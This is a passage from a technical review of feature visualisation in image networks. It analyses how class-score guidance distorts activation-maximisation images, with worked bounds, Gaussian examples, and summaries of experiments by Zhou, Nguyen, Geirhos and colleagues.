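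In the two-pixel case, the squared-length penalty again acts as a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The unit's activation moves the centre of the distribution from zero to $(1, 0)$, and the class term then moves it to $(1, w)$. The KL divergence between the distributions with and without the class term is $w^2/2$, or 4.5 nats at $w = 3$.

### A lower bound on the distortion

Zhou and colleagues, whose paper is a poster at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, use $q_\beta$ as the baseline. They define the distortion as the smallest departure from that baseline that meets the class requirement and keeps the average activation at $m$:

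$$\delta(m, r) = \min_q \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[a] = m,\quad \mathbb{E}_q[f] \ge r.$$

(Their definition uses an infimum, in case no distribution attains the minimum.) They prove that

$$\delta(m, r) \ge \max_{\eta \ge 0}\left\{\eta r - \log \mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}\left[e^{\eta f}\right]\right\}.$$

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $q$ be any distribution that satisfies the two conditions, and choose any $\eta \ge 0$. Apply the Gibbs variational principle with $\nu = q_\beta$ and $g = \eta f$:

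$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) \ge \eta\, \mathbb{E}_q[f] - \log \mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}\left[e^{\eta f}\right].$$

Since $\mathbb{E}_q[f] \ge r$ and $\eta \ge 0$, replacing $\mathbb{E}_q[f]$ with $r$ cannot increase the right side. The inequality therefore still holds for every allowed $q$ and every $\eta \ge 0$. Choosing the $\eta$ that maximises the right side gives the bound.

The bound is positive when $r$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}[f]$, the images' average class score before a class term is added. The expression in braces is zero at $\eta = 0$, and its slope there is $r - \mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}[f]$. When this slope is positive, the maximum is above zero and some distortion is unavoidable. If $r$ is at or below the average, the maximum is zero, and the distortion is also zero because $q_\beta$ already satisfies both conditions.

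### A Gaussian example

Zhou and colleagues don't work through a numerical example of the bound. The following calculation is independent of their paper.

Suppose that, among the images in $q_\beta$, the activation and the class score have a joint normal distribution. Each has a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the class score has a mean of 0. The class requirement is $r = 2$, which is two standard deviations above the mean class score.

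For a class score with mean 0 and variance 1, $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\eta f}] = \eta^2/2$. The bound is therefore the maximum of $2\eta - \eta^2/2$, which is 2 nats and occurs at $\eta = 2$.

The bound is exact if the activation is allowed to rise, because tilting the baseline by $e^{2f}$ meets the class requirement and attains the bound. This tilt raises the average activation by $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, since images with high class scores tend to excite the unit.

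The definition of distortion doesn't allow this, because it fixes the average activation at $m$. To find the cost with the activation fixed, split the class score into a part that follows the activation and a remainder that is independent of it. The remainder has a variance of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. Since the first part can't move on average, the remainder has to supply the whole increase of 2, which costs

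$$\frac{2^2}{2 \times 0.64} = 3.125 \text{ nats}.$$

The bound leaves out the extra 1.125 nats because its proof does not use the condition $\mathbb{E}_q[a] = m$. Including the activation in $g$, as $g = \eta f + \alpha a$ where $\alpha$ can be negative, gives the full 3.125 nats.

To see how large the distortion is, suppose someone is shown one image, drawn with equal probability from the baseline or the distorted distribution, and can measure both its activation and its class score. Their best possible guess about which distribution it came from would be right 89% of the time, or 84% in the version where the activation is free to rise.

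The example also shows that the activation can stay the same while what produces it changes. Suppose the activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among natural images, and the target is $m = 3$. Without a class requirement, reaching the target takes a weight of $\beta = 3$ on the unit. With the requirement, the weights that meet both targets are $\beta = 1.125$ on the unit and $\eta = 3.125$ on the class. The average activation is still 3, but the class score now contributes $0.6 \times 3.125 = 1.875$ of it, which is more than half.

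### What the distortion measures

Zhou and colleagues conclude that images made with a class term may mainly reflect the task. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it only measures the departure from $q_\beta$, which they defined as the right answer.

Their own definitions make the gap clear. They express faithfulness as high average activation and interpretability as closeness to natural images. The distortion compares distributions with the same average activation, so by their measure the two are equally faithful. The inequality behind the prompt information bottleneck then becomes an equality:

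$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta).$$

The distortion is therefore exactly the additional departure from natural images. By their definitions, adding a class term reduces interpretability but leaves faithfulness unchanged. Whether it reduces interpretability depends on the definition, since people may find a picture easier to understand if it resembles a class they know.

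A better argument for their conclusion is that tilting by activation changes how common each level of activation is but not the mix of images at that level, whereas adding a class score can change the mix. Images with the same activation $a$ all get the same factor $e^{\beta a}$, so if 10% of the natural images that give a snow unit an activation of 5 contain a sled, 10% still do after the tilt. Suppose we then add a "dog sled" score with $\eta = 1$, and a sled raises that score by 2. The odds of a sled among these images go up by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the share with a sled rises from 10% to 45%. All these images activate the unit equally, so its activation can't be the reason for the change.

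This is a good reason not to label such pictures "what the unit detects". But even the original 10% comes from how often snow and sleds appear together in natural images, not from the unit. So $q_\beta$ has the same problem with accompanying objects as the image generators.

### The image prior also comes from outside

In the formula for $q_{\beta,\eta}$, the image prior and the class term each multiply an image's probability by a number that doesn't depend on the unit. As the previous section showed with Bayes' rule, adding $\log p(c \mid x)$ with a weight of 1 is the same as replacing the general prior $p(x)$ with the class-specific $p(x \mid c)$. The result is a distorted picture of the unit if the reference distribution is natural images, but it has no distortion if the reference is images of class $c$, because exponential tilting of that reference gives the same result without a class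 term. *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) describes exponential tilting as the "least biased deformation" of a reference distribution with a given average, but doesn't specify which reference to use.

Zhou and colleagues chose natural images because people can recognise what they contain and because the network they study learned from such images. They accept that a different field might need a different reference. For seismic imaging, they suggest reconstructed maps of the speed of sound underground, because people can't interpret the raw waveforms. The same reasoning can justify starting from images of a class, since someone investigating mistakes in a dog classifier may reasonably want to know how a unit behaves on dogs.

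Activating the unit also requires moving away from natural images, so distance from the reference isn't a fault in itself. Zhou and colleagues measured this shift for one feature of DINOv3 using KID, a score that is larger when two sets of images differ more. Two sets that their diffusion model generated without guidance had a KID of 0.32. When they guided the sampler to an average activation of 6.2, the KID from an unguided set rose to 29.7, and at an activation of 16.2 it was 64.7. They treat this shift as the feature's influence, which is what they want to show. The theorem gives no way to tell whether a shift is an explanation or a distortion.

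The theorem also does not depend on $f$ being a class score. The bound would be the same if $f$ were average brightness, the activation of another unit or the negative of a smoothness penalty. So if the theorem were enough to show that class terms make pictures unfaithful, it would show the same for hand-designed limits whenever they change the images. Zhou and colleagues criticise those limits for adding their own biases to the picture. Their diffusion model also has biases, but the theorem uses the model as the reference and so does not count them as error.

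### How large the forced change is

The inequality guarantees a positive KL divergence whenever $r$ exceeds the existing average class score, but the divergence can be tiny. In the Gaussian example with the activation fixed, lowering $r$ from 2 to 0.2 reduces the divergence to 0.031 nats, because it grows with the square of the required increase in the average class score. By Pinsker's inequality, which Zhou and colleagues use in their analysis, a divergence of this size can change the share of images with any particular property by at most 12.5 percentage points.

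How much is lost by adding the class requirement also depends on how closely the unit is related to the class. Whether a closer relationship makes the loss larger or smaller depends on how researchers set the requirement. The table extends the Gaussian example, again as an independent calculation. In this example, both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across natural images, and the average activation is fixed at 3.

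| Correlation between activation and class score | Average class score before the class term | Cost of raising it by 2 | Cost of raising it to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 nats | 4.5 nats |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 10.5 nats | 0.2 nats |

Raising the class score by a fixed amount distorts the picture most for the units most closely tied to the class, because it is hard to change the class score without also changing the unit's activation. But images that strongly activate those units already score highly for the class, so they need little change to reach a fixed score. A class term could therefore distort the picture of a snow unit much less for "dog sled" than for "bee", if researchers set the same target score for both.

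A large divergence doesn't necessarily mean that most of the images change, either. Suppose nine in ten images still come from the baseline, and the remaining one in ten comes from a group with a baseline probability of one in ten billion. The divergence is then about 2 nats, as in the first version of the Gaussian example. A requirement on the average class score allows this, because a few images with very high scores can make up for many ordinary ones.

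Zhou and colleagues don't report the value of their bound for any unit in a real network. Their evidence that the effect can be large comes from a separate experiment, in which they added a CLIP score while keeping the activation roughly equal. Estimating the bound would require averaging $e^{\eta f}$ over images from $q_\beta$. At large $\eta$, rare images with very high class scores could dominate that average. The sampler also only approximates $q_\beta$.

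### When the picture answers a different question

According to *Feature Visualization*, the choice of objective depends on what the examples are supposed to show. From that point of view, adding a class term changes what the images show, from what natural images look like when they activate the unit strongly to what they look like when they also score highly for the class.

If the class score comes from the classifier under study, the second question is also about that classifier. In the snow example, pictures with more sleds correctly show what kind of image both excites the snow unit and leads this network to predict "dog sled".

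Zhou and colleagues partly agree. In an appendix, they write that task-guided explanations suit questions such as which spurious features a classifier uses for a label, and that they aren't arguing these explanations are invalid. They object to using them as pictures of an internal feature.

The theorem depends only on the values of $f$, so it applies in the same way whether the class score comes from the network under study or from an outside model. If both gave every image the same score, the distortion would be identical. An outside model's score is still harder to defend, because it can be high for features that the network never learned.

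## Experiments that change the guidance and compare the images

The lower bound on the distortion shows that a class term must change the images if it raises their average class score, but it doesn't show how much they change in a real network. One way to find out is to keep the network and the unit fixed, change what else guides the search, and compare the images.

### Adding a CLIP score to one feature

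Zhou and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a single transcoder feature of DINOv3. They guided EnergyDPS with two scores at once: the feature's activation and, with weight $\eta$, CLIP's score for how well the image matches a fixed prompt. The prompt described a photograph of a great white shark close to the camera, seen from the side and slightly below, with its mouth slightly open. It also specified clear blue water, rays of sunlight and small fish. The main result consists of four images:

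| Image | Feature activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.80 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 16.67 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 17.74 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 16.07 | 40.8 |

The CLIP score rises almost tenfold, while the activation stays within 6% of its average. Zhou and colleagues report that the content of the images changes greatly.

They matched the activations because an image's content can also change with the activation alone. In a separate test without CLIP, they generated images at increasing activations of a feature that seems to respond to tennis. The images at low activations showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no clear ball, while those at high activations consistently contained a tennis ball. A similar effect probably doesn't explain the shark result, because the activation there doesn't rise or fall steadily with the CLIP score. It is highest in the third image and lowest in the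 fourth.

The experiment shows that an activation near 17 doesn't determine what the image depicts. A viewer who saw only the fourth image could easily misattribute the prompt's content to the feature, and couldn't detect the error from the activation.

This experiment is much weaker evidence about how large the effect usually is, since it covers one feature, one prompt and four images. Zhou and colleagues don't report which feature they used or the values of $\eta$. A small weight might have been enough to change the images, since with $\eta = 0.1$ the CLIP term would multiply the probability of the fourth image relative to the first by about 39. EnergyDPS also starts from random noise, so repeated runs with the same settings give different images. Several images at each CLIP score would show how much of the change is due to chance.

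Even when the activation is matched, the feature can respond to very different amounts of each image. The activation score is 0.3 times the feature's highest response plus 0.7 times its average response over all 256 positions. A response of 17 at every position gives a score of 17, but a response of 56 at one position and zero everywhere else also gives about 17. The feature could therefore respond to most of the first image and only a small patch of the fourth. A map of its responses would help show whether it responds to the shark or to something else in the scene.

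The guidance also differed from an ordinary class term because it came from an outside model, as DINOv3 has no class outputs, and the prompt specified a viewpoint, lighting and surroundings as well as a subject. A CLIP score can keep rising as these details improve, even after a classifier's log-probability for "great white shark" would have levelled off, so a classifier's own class score could have quite a different effect.

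### Using a reference image instead of a prompt

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a score that contains no text and no class:

$$f_y(x) = -\lVert x - y \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $y$ is a fixed reference image, and the score rises as the pixels get closer to it. With the activation again roughly matched, stronger guidance made the images look more like the reference.

The two-pixel unit $a = 2x_1 - x_2$ shows how this can happen. With the usual squared-length penalty and no other guidance, the best image is $(2, -1)$, where the activation is 5. Now add a pull of strength $w$ towards the reference $(3, 1)$, so that the search maximises

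$$2x_1 - x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert_2^2 - \tfrac{w}{2}\lVert x - y \rVert_2^2.$$

The maximum is at

$$x = \frac{(2, -1) + w\,(3, 1)}{1 + w}.$$

The image is at $(2.5, 0)$ when $w = 1$ and at $(2.8, 0.6)$ when $w = 4$. The activation is 5 in both cases because the reference also has an activation of 5 and the image only moves along the line between the two points.

This variant supports the general point but weakens the claim about classes. If a reference image can also dominate the picture, the CLIP result doesn't show that class information distorts images more than other guidance does. Showing that would require comparing a class term with a term unrelated to any class at equal strength, for example with both moving the images equally far from the original distribution, as measured by the KL divergence.

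### Activating two class outputs together

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used their generator method, DGN-AM, to activate two class outputs of CaffeNet at once. Simply adding the two activations often let one dominate. For example, if "bell pepper" was easier to activate than "candle", the image showed a pepper and no candles.

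They fixed this by penalising the difference between the activations:

$$J(h) = a_1(G(h)) + a_2(G(h)) - \lambda R(h) - \gamma\,\lvert a_1(G(h)) - a_2(G(h)) \rvert.$$

Suppose the generator's code has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a fixed length of 1. The pepper activation is $3h_1$ and the candle activation is $h_2$. Maximising their sum gives activations of 2.85 for pepper and 0.32 for candle. If $\gamma$ is large enough to force the two activations to be equal, both become 0.95. The sum falls from 3.16 to 1.90, but the image now has to activate both outputs rather than mainly the pepper one. A class score added to a hidden unit's activation could likewise dominate the search if it is easier to raise.

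The balanced searches combined the two subjects in several ways. Pairing goldfish with brambling, a kind of finch, produced an image of a red brambling. Pairing dining table with brambling produced a bird sitting on a table, and pairing American lobster with candles produced people eating a lobster from a plate.

Nguyen and colleagues made about 30 different images for the brambling output by pairing it with other outputs. They thought such images could reveal new facets of a unit, meaning other kinds of image that it responds to. Zhou and colleagues would take similar changes in a hidden feature's images as evidence that the second objective had taken over. Neither interpretation follows from the images alone. For example, a picture of a brambling on a table may excite the brambling output only because of the bird. The 2016 objective also balanced the two outputs within each image but did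 not keep the brambling activation constant across images.

The same paper briefly describes replacing the logit with the class probability for classes that look alike. The images for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable with the logit but showed distinct patterns with the probability. This fits the earlier calculation that maximising the probability favours features that separate similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues called the result preliminary, didn't publish the images, and said that interpreting them would take more work.

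### The classifier's own score for a hidden unit

A test of the usual kind of class term would combine a hidden unit's activation with a class probability from the same classifier and vary the weight. Pennisi and colleagues use this combination to look for spurious features, but they fix the weight at 1. The main text of their paper doesn't compare the images with ones made at other weights or without the class term.

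An experiment could compare images made with class weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 for hidden units in the last layer before the class outputs of a ResNet-50. For each unit, it would use the same random starts at every class weight and adjust the weight on the unit's activation to keep that activation constant. It could also pair each unit with one class whose score depends heavily on it and one whose score barely does. In the Gaussian example, reaching a fixed class score distorted the images less when the unit and the class were closely related, and the pairs would test whether this also happens in a trained network. DEXTER already accepts hidden units and class outputs as joint targets, so it would only need an adjustable weight between them.

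### Changing the source of realism

Other experiments from 2016 kept the class guidance and changed the image prior. They used AlexNet-type classifiers and generators that are primitive by today's standards, so they are useful mainly as examples of how to separate the terms. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, compared several versions of their sampler:

| What the search changes | Source of realism | Outcome |
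|---|---|---|
| Pixels | A denoising autoencoder for images | Poor model of real images; successive samples change slowly |
| The generator's code | The generator and a simple penalty (DGN-AM) | Realistic images, but different starts lead to much the same picture |
| The generator's code | The generator, a denoising autoencoder for codes, and added noise | Samples change faster than in the pixel version but look much like DGN-AM's |
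| The generator's code | The generator and an encoder, used together as the autoencoder | Samples change faster and look better than DGN-AM's |

The best images came from a modified form of the last version, which they trained without noise and with one fewer training objective.

These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of each term. The third version adds both a learned prior and noise to DGN-AM, so its result can't be attributed to either one alone. But the images barely changed, which suggests that adding both terms was not enough to improve them much. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that their autoencoder had learned a poor model of realistic codes. The fourth version replaced it with an autoencoder that had to produce a realistic image as an intermediate step, and the results improved.

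The choice of prior also affected what a class output seemed to represent. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, DGN-AM produced close-ups with almost the same composition and a green background. The best Plug and Play version produced a much wider range of images, closer to the variety among random cardoon photographs. Someone who saw only the DGN-AM images might think the output required a close-up. None of these versions removes a class score from a hidden unit's objective, so comparing them does not show the effect of a class term.

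### Training networks on altered images

A generator that makes every image look realistic could hide what the network has learned. To test for this, the DGN-AM paper trained networks on deliberately unrealistic images and used the same generator on them.

One experiment used three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each trained on 2,000 classes. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half were altered copies of them. The copied images were cut into quarters and rejoined in random order for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third.

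The images for the ordinary classes often had coherent shapes, natural colours and sharp detail. Those for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. Within each comparison, the network and generator were the same, so the generator can't explain the difference.

However, the design made the alterations especially likely to appear. "Goldfish" and "cut-up goldfish" differ only in the cutting, so the network had to detect it to tell them apart. The test covered class outputs and obvious changes to the whole image, so it doesn't show whether the generator adds a branch to an image for a hidden unit that responds only to birds.

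In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues investigated why the images for some classes lacked a clear overall shape. They took five such classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", and moved the photographs with a standard view into five new classes. They then trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The images generated for the new classes showed standard views, such as a whole bus with its wheels and windows, while those for the classes with the remaining photographs did not. Before the split, only 2% of the school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby cat photographs had shown a standard view, compared with 31% for "table lamp", which had produced clear images from the start. This suggests that the missing structure was due more to the training photographs than to a limit of the generator.

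The generator still clearly affected image quality. It had been trained to reconstruct images from CaffeNet's activations, and it worked best when visualising CaffeNet itself. Images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, although all three networks were trained on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator was less suited to these architectures, or that the gradient weakened as it passed through more layers. In either case, a poor image from this method doesn't show that the network learned a poor representation.

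They also used DGN-AM to visualise hidden units in CaffeNet and compared the images with ones made using hand-designed limits. The two methods often agreed on what a unit detected, although they produce images very differently. This is good evidence that the images in those cases reflect the units. But DGN-AM rendered human and animal faces badly, so it could make a real face detector look like it detects something else.

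### Starting a prompt search from the wrong word

Carnemolla and colleagues tried to test for generator bias in DEXTER by starting each search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". Across their usual 30 classes, the classifier assigned 76.8% of the resulting images to the target class, compared with 75.4% after ordinary starts.

This is good evidence that DEXTER can recover from a bad first word, but it isn't a strong test of the generator, because both conditions used the same Stable Diffusion model. If that model tends to put tigers in jungles, changing the first word won't remove the jungle.

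Searches with similar scores can also produce different prompts. In the "patio" example, the search with the misleading start passed through words such as "house" and "pool" and ended with "residence" instead of "patio". Changing the diffusion model while keeping the classifier and search method fixed would test the generator more directly.

### Prompt-guided images of two hidden features

Zhou and colleagues compared four ways to visualise features 81 and 9863 of the DINOv3 transcoder. They retrieved the four ImageNet photographs that activated each feature most, and made images with MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS. Feature 81 seems to respond to heart shapes and feature 9863 to wing-like patterns, although these labels are the researchers' own summaries of the pictures. They judged the DiffExplainer images less interpretable than those from EnergyDPS.

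For feature 9863, the DiffExplainer images had an activation of 16.5, compared with 15.8 for EnergyDPS and 14.7 for MACO. As in the shark experiment, the images had a high activation but did not show what the other methods suggested.

This comparison tests the use of a prompt and not the effect of a class term, because no class score guided the DiffExplainer images.

Methods can produce different images for the same unit even when none of them has failed. For one DINOv3 neuron, Zhou and colleagues found that the top photographs varied widely in content and MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS produced very different images. They suggest that the neuron mixes several patterns. If so, each method may have found a different part of what the neuron responds to. This explanation fits the transcoder features less well. For many of them, only DiffExplainer's images differed from the rest, which suggests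 that its prompt or diffusion model is the more likely cause.

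## How networks process the optimised images

Images made without a class term are the obvious baseline for judging images made with one, but even they may excite their units in ways that photographs don't. If so, they are a poor guide to how the network normally works.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They used Olah and colleagues' 2017 method to make images for class outputs, because each of those units has a known target class. If the image for the "cat" output shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

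Activations were compared using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation in a layer with its rank and correlates the ranks. For example, the activations 5, 1 and 3 have a correlation of 1 with 90, 2 and 10, because both lists have the same order. Unrelated orders give a correlation near 0.

Any two images have something in common, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the result for each layer using two baselines:

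$$s = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between photographs of one class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. For example, if these are 0.32, 0.40 and 0.30, the score is $0.02/0.10 = 0.2$. The score is 1 when optimised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 when they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

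The similarity score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may have unusual edges and colours, so low scores in the earliest layers matter less. Low scores in the middle layers are more serious because units there respond to textures and parts of objects. These results suggest that the network processes optimised images differently from natural images, even when both produce the same class output.

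The test covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten optimised images for each, because comparing every pair of images for all 1,000 classes would have taken centuries. It compared activations position by position, so two images with the same parts in different places get a lower similarity score. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, which lowers the upper baseline, but optimised images could still lose more because many contain scattered fragments. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

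An ordinary change of dataset isn't enough to explain why optimised images score badly. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard networks lose about 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy, and NINCO has only objects from outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more alike inside the network than optimised images and ImageNet photographs were, except in the last few layers.

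### A higher score can come with a worse picture

Geirhos and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient. In their example, which is directly relevant to class terms, all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. An optimised image of a cow on grass would pass the test because the network processes it like a photograph, even though the unit does not respond to the cow.

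A class term for "cow" could add a cow to the image. The image's activations would then be more like those of cow photographs, but the image would represent the unit less well. A higher similarity score from adding a class term is therefore not evidence that the image represents the unit better.

Görgün and colleagues measured how often networks assign an optimised image to the class it was made for. ResNet-50 did so for only 21% of the images from the older Fourier method and 29% of MACO's, but for 99.9% of VITAL's. Across the five networks they tested, MACO's figure ranged from 9% to 66%. The misclassified images may have raised another class's logit more than the intended one's, as with the hartebeest and the impala.

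In a t-SNE plot of activations in the last hidden layer for five dog breeds, the photographs formed five clusters. VITAL's images fell near the centres of the correct clusters, while the Fourier images for all five breeds grouped together, away from any photographs. This is weaker evidence than the classification results because t-SNE reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances. VITAL's good results are also partly due to its objective, which rewards activations like those of the class photographs.

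### The best image can be untypical

Zhou and colleagues list "typical set mismatch" among the biases of activation maximisation. This is the problem, described in the section on image generators, that in high dimensions almost no samples lie near the most probable image.

If an image is made of 100 numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the most probable image is all zeros, but a typical image is at a Euclidean distance of about 10 from it.

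Very few images lie within half that distance. A ball of radius 5 in 100 dimensions has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times less volume than a ball of radius 10. The probability density inside the smaller ball is at most $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, times the density at radius 10, which is the lowest density in the larger ball. The chance of landing in the smaller ball is therefore less than

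$$\frac{e^{50}}{2^{100}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-9},$$

which is well below one in a million. The exact chance is about $10^{-15}$.

An untypical image can still explain a unit well, because it can leave out everything that doesn't affect the unit. If a unit's activation is $3x_1$, the other 99 numbers in the image have no effect on it, and the penalised search returns $(3, 0, \dots, 0)$. Samples from the distribution tilted by the activation also have a first number of about 3, but their other 99 numbers vary at random.

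It also resembles the samples more than they resemble each other. Its cosine similarity with a typical sample is about $3/\sqrt{109} \approx 0.29$, compared with about $9/109 \approx 0.08$ between two typical samples. If the images for Inception-V1 were untypical only in this way, they should score above 1 in the layer-by-layer test. They score near 0, which suggests that they contain patterns not found in photographs, or are missing patterns that photographs of a class share.

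### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method whose images do score above 1. It starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximises

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda \lVert g(\tau(x)) - g(\tau(x_0)) \rVert,$$

where $g$ gives the activations in a chosen layer, usually an early one, and $\tau$ is a random transformation that the method applies to both images. The penalty keeps the network's early response close to its response to the photograph.

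The paper uses Geirhos and colleagues' approach, with Pearson correlation, and also finds that conventional optimised images follow unnatural paths. On average, the accentuated images for a class were more like photographs of that class than those photographs were like each other. The paper calls them "supernatural images". As the 100-number example suggests, one reason may be that accentuation strengthens what photographs of a class share without adding to the ways they differ.

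How networks process the optimised images depends on the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the results drift towards conventional optimised images, and at high values they barely differ from the starting photograph. Part of the improvement comes from the method's design, because the search starts from natural activations and the penalty grows as it moves away from them.

The method can also produce a convincing picture of something that isn't in the original image. The paper starts from a photograph of an iguana and strengthens the class outputs that the photograph suppresses most, including "school bus". The image changes so much that a viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the iguana. To prevent this, the method adds a map that hides the parts of the image that had little effect on the unit.

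### Predicting a unit's response from its maximum

Better images may not solve the problem, because a maximum reveals little about the rest of a function. Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that every pixel lies between 0 and 1, and that a viewer knows the inputs where a function $f$ is lowest and highest, along with its values there:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max}).$$

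The viewer then uses some rule $D$ to predict $f(x)$ for every other input. One rule is to always guess halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, which can never be wrong by more than half the range. For several broad classes of function, the theorem shows that no rule has a better guarantee. For every $f$ in such a class, there is another function $f'$ in the class with the same $\Phi$ and

$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

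Two functions of a single pixel show why. Both rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, but one climbs slowly to 0.01 at the midpoint and then steeply, while the other climbs steeply to 0.99 at the midpoint and then slowly. Their lowest and highest points are identical, so the viewer must make the same prediction for both. At the midpoint, that prediction will be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. If the slow parts were flat, the error would be at least 0.5.

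The table lists the classes of function that Geirhos and colleagues summarise. The middle column shows whether the viewer can reliably predict $f(x)$, either exactly or to within a chosen margin. The last column shows whether the viewer can do the easier task of telling if $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can predict its value? | Can tell which extreme is closer? |
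|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| It has a known limit on how fast it changes | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
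| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter. If the function is a straight line with one input, two known points determine it.

Two units with several inputs can reach the same maximum and minimum on the same images but respond differently to other images. For example, when pixels run from 0 to 1, the two-pixel units $a = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $b = 1 + x_1 - 2x_2$ both have their maximum of 2 at $(1, 0)$ and their minimum of −1 at $(0, 1)$. When both pixels are 1, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so $a$ is closer to its maximum and $b$ is closer to its minimum.

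An image prior can help here. With the squared-length penalty and no limits on the pixels, the two searches end at $(2, -1)$ and $(1, -2)$, the weights of the two units. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point in a remark about linear functions. Adding the class score from the first section, $x_1 + 2x_2$, moves the image for $a$ to $(3, 1)$, which no longer shows that unit's weights. In this simple case, a viewer who knew the class score could subtract its weights to recover the unit's. A deep network has no fixed pixel weights to subtract, because the effect of each pixel depends on the rest of the image.

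The theorem is a worst-case result in two ways. A prediction fails if it is badly wrong for a single input, even if it is good for nearly all photographs. The class of trained networks also allows any training data, so the result doesn't use anything specific to networks trained on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could learn, but they leave open how often training produces them. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for an unknown network, but it doesn't show that optimised images are usually misleading.

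### Using the images to suggest hypotheses

Researchers could reply that they don't need to predict every response from one image. If the image looks like snow, they can guess that the unit detects snow, then test the guess on photographs with and without snow. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the new information comes from the test.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images for exploration but not for confirmation, and they advise combining them with real photographs and other methods. They also want anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the layer-by-layer comparison. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself.

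This reply also makes class terms easier to defend, since a hypothesis can come from anywhere as long as someone tests it. However, a class term tends to lead researchers to hypotheses about the chosen class. A researcher who had added the "dog sled" score to the snow unit's objective might spend their time testing whether the unit responds to sleds.

An optimised image can also fail to show the feature a researcher needs to find. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) asked entrants to find trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. Tagade and Rumbelow, whose entry was called Prototype Generation, found that maximising a logit tended to bring out the strong natural features of a class and obscure subtler ones such as trojans. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but expected that their method might still struggle to find trojans at scale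 when a network had learned many other features for the target class.

People can also alter a network so that its visualisations change while its ordinary behaviour stays almost the same. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on the visualisations.

For the longer term, Geirhos and colleagues suggest either moving away from activation maximisation or building networks with a simpler structure. If simpler functions are easier to understand from an optimised image, units that behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. They tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using existing scores for how well people could interpret them. For each unit, they started from the 20 photographs that activated it most, ran gradient ascent and measured how much the gradient's direction changed between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier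 to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score. But a second measure of linearity, based on how far the path of the whole search was from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

Training can also make a network easier to visualise. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify correctly even after someone has changed the image slightly to mislead it. The network's weights $\theta$ minimise

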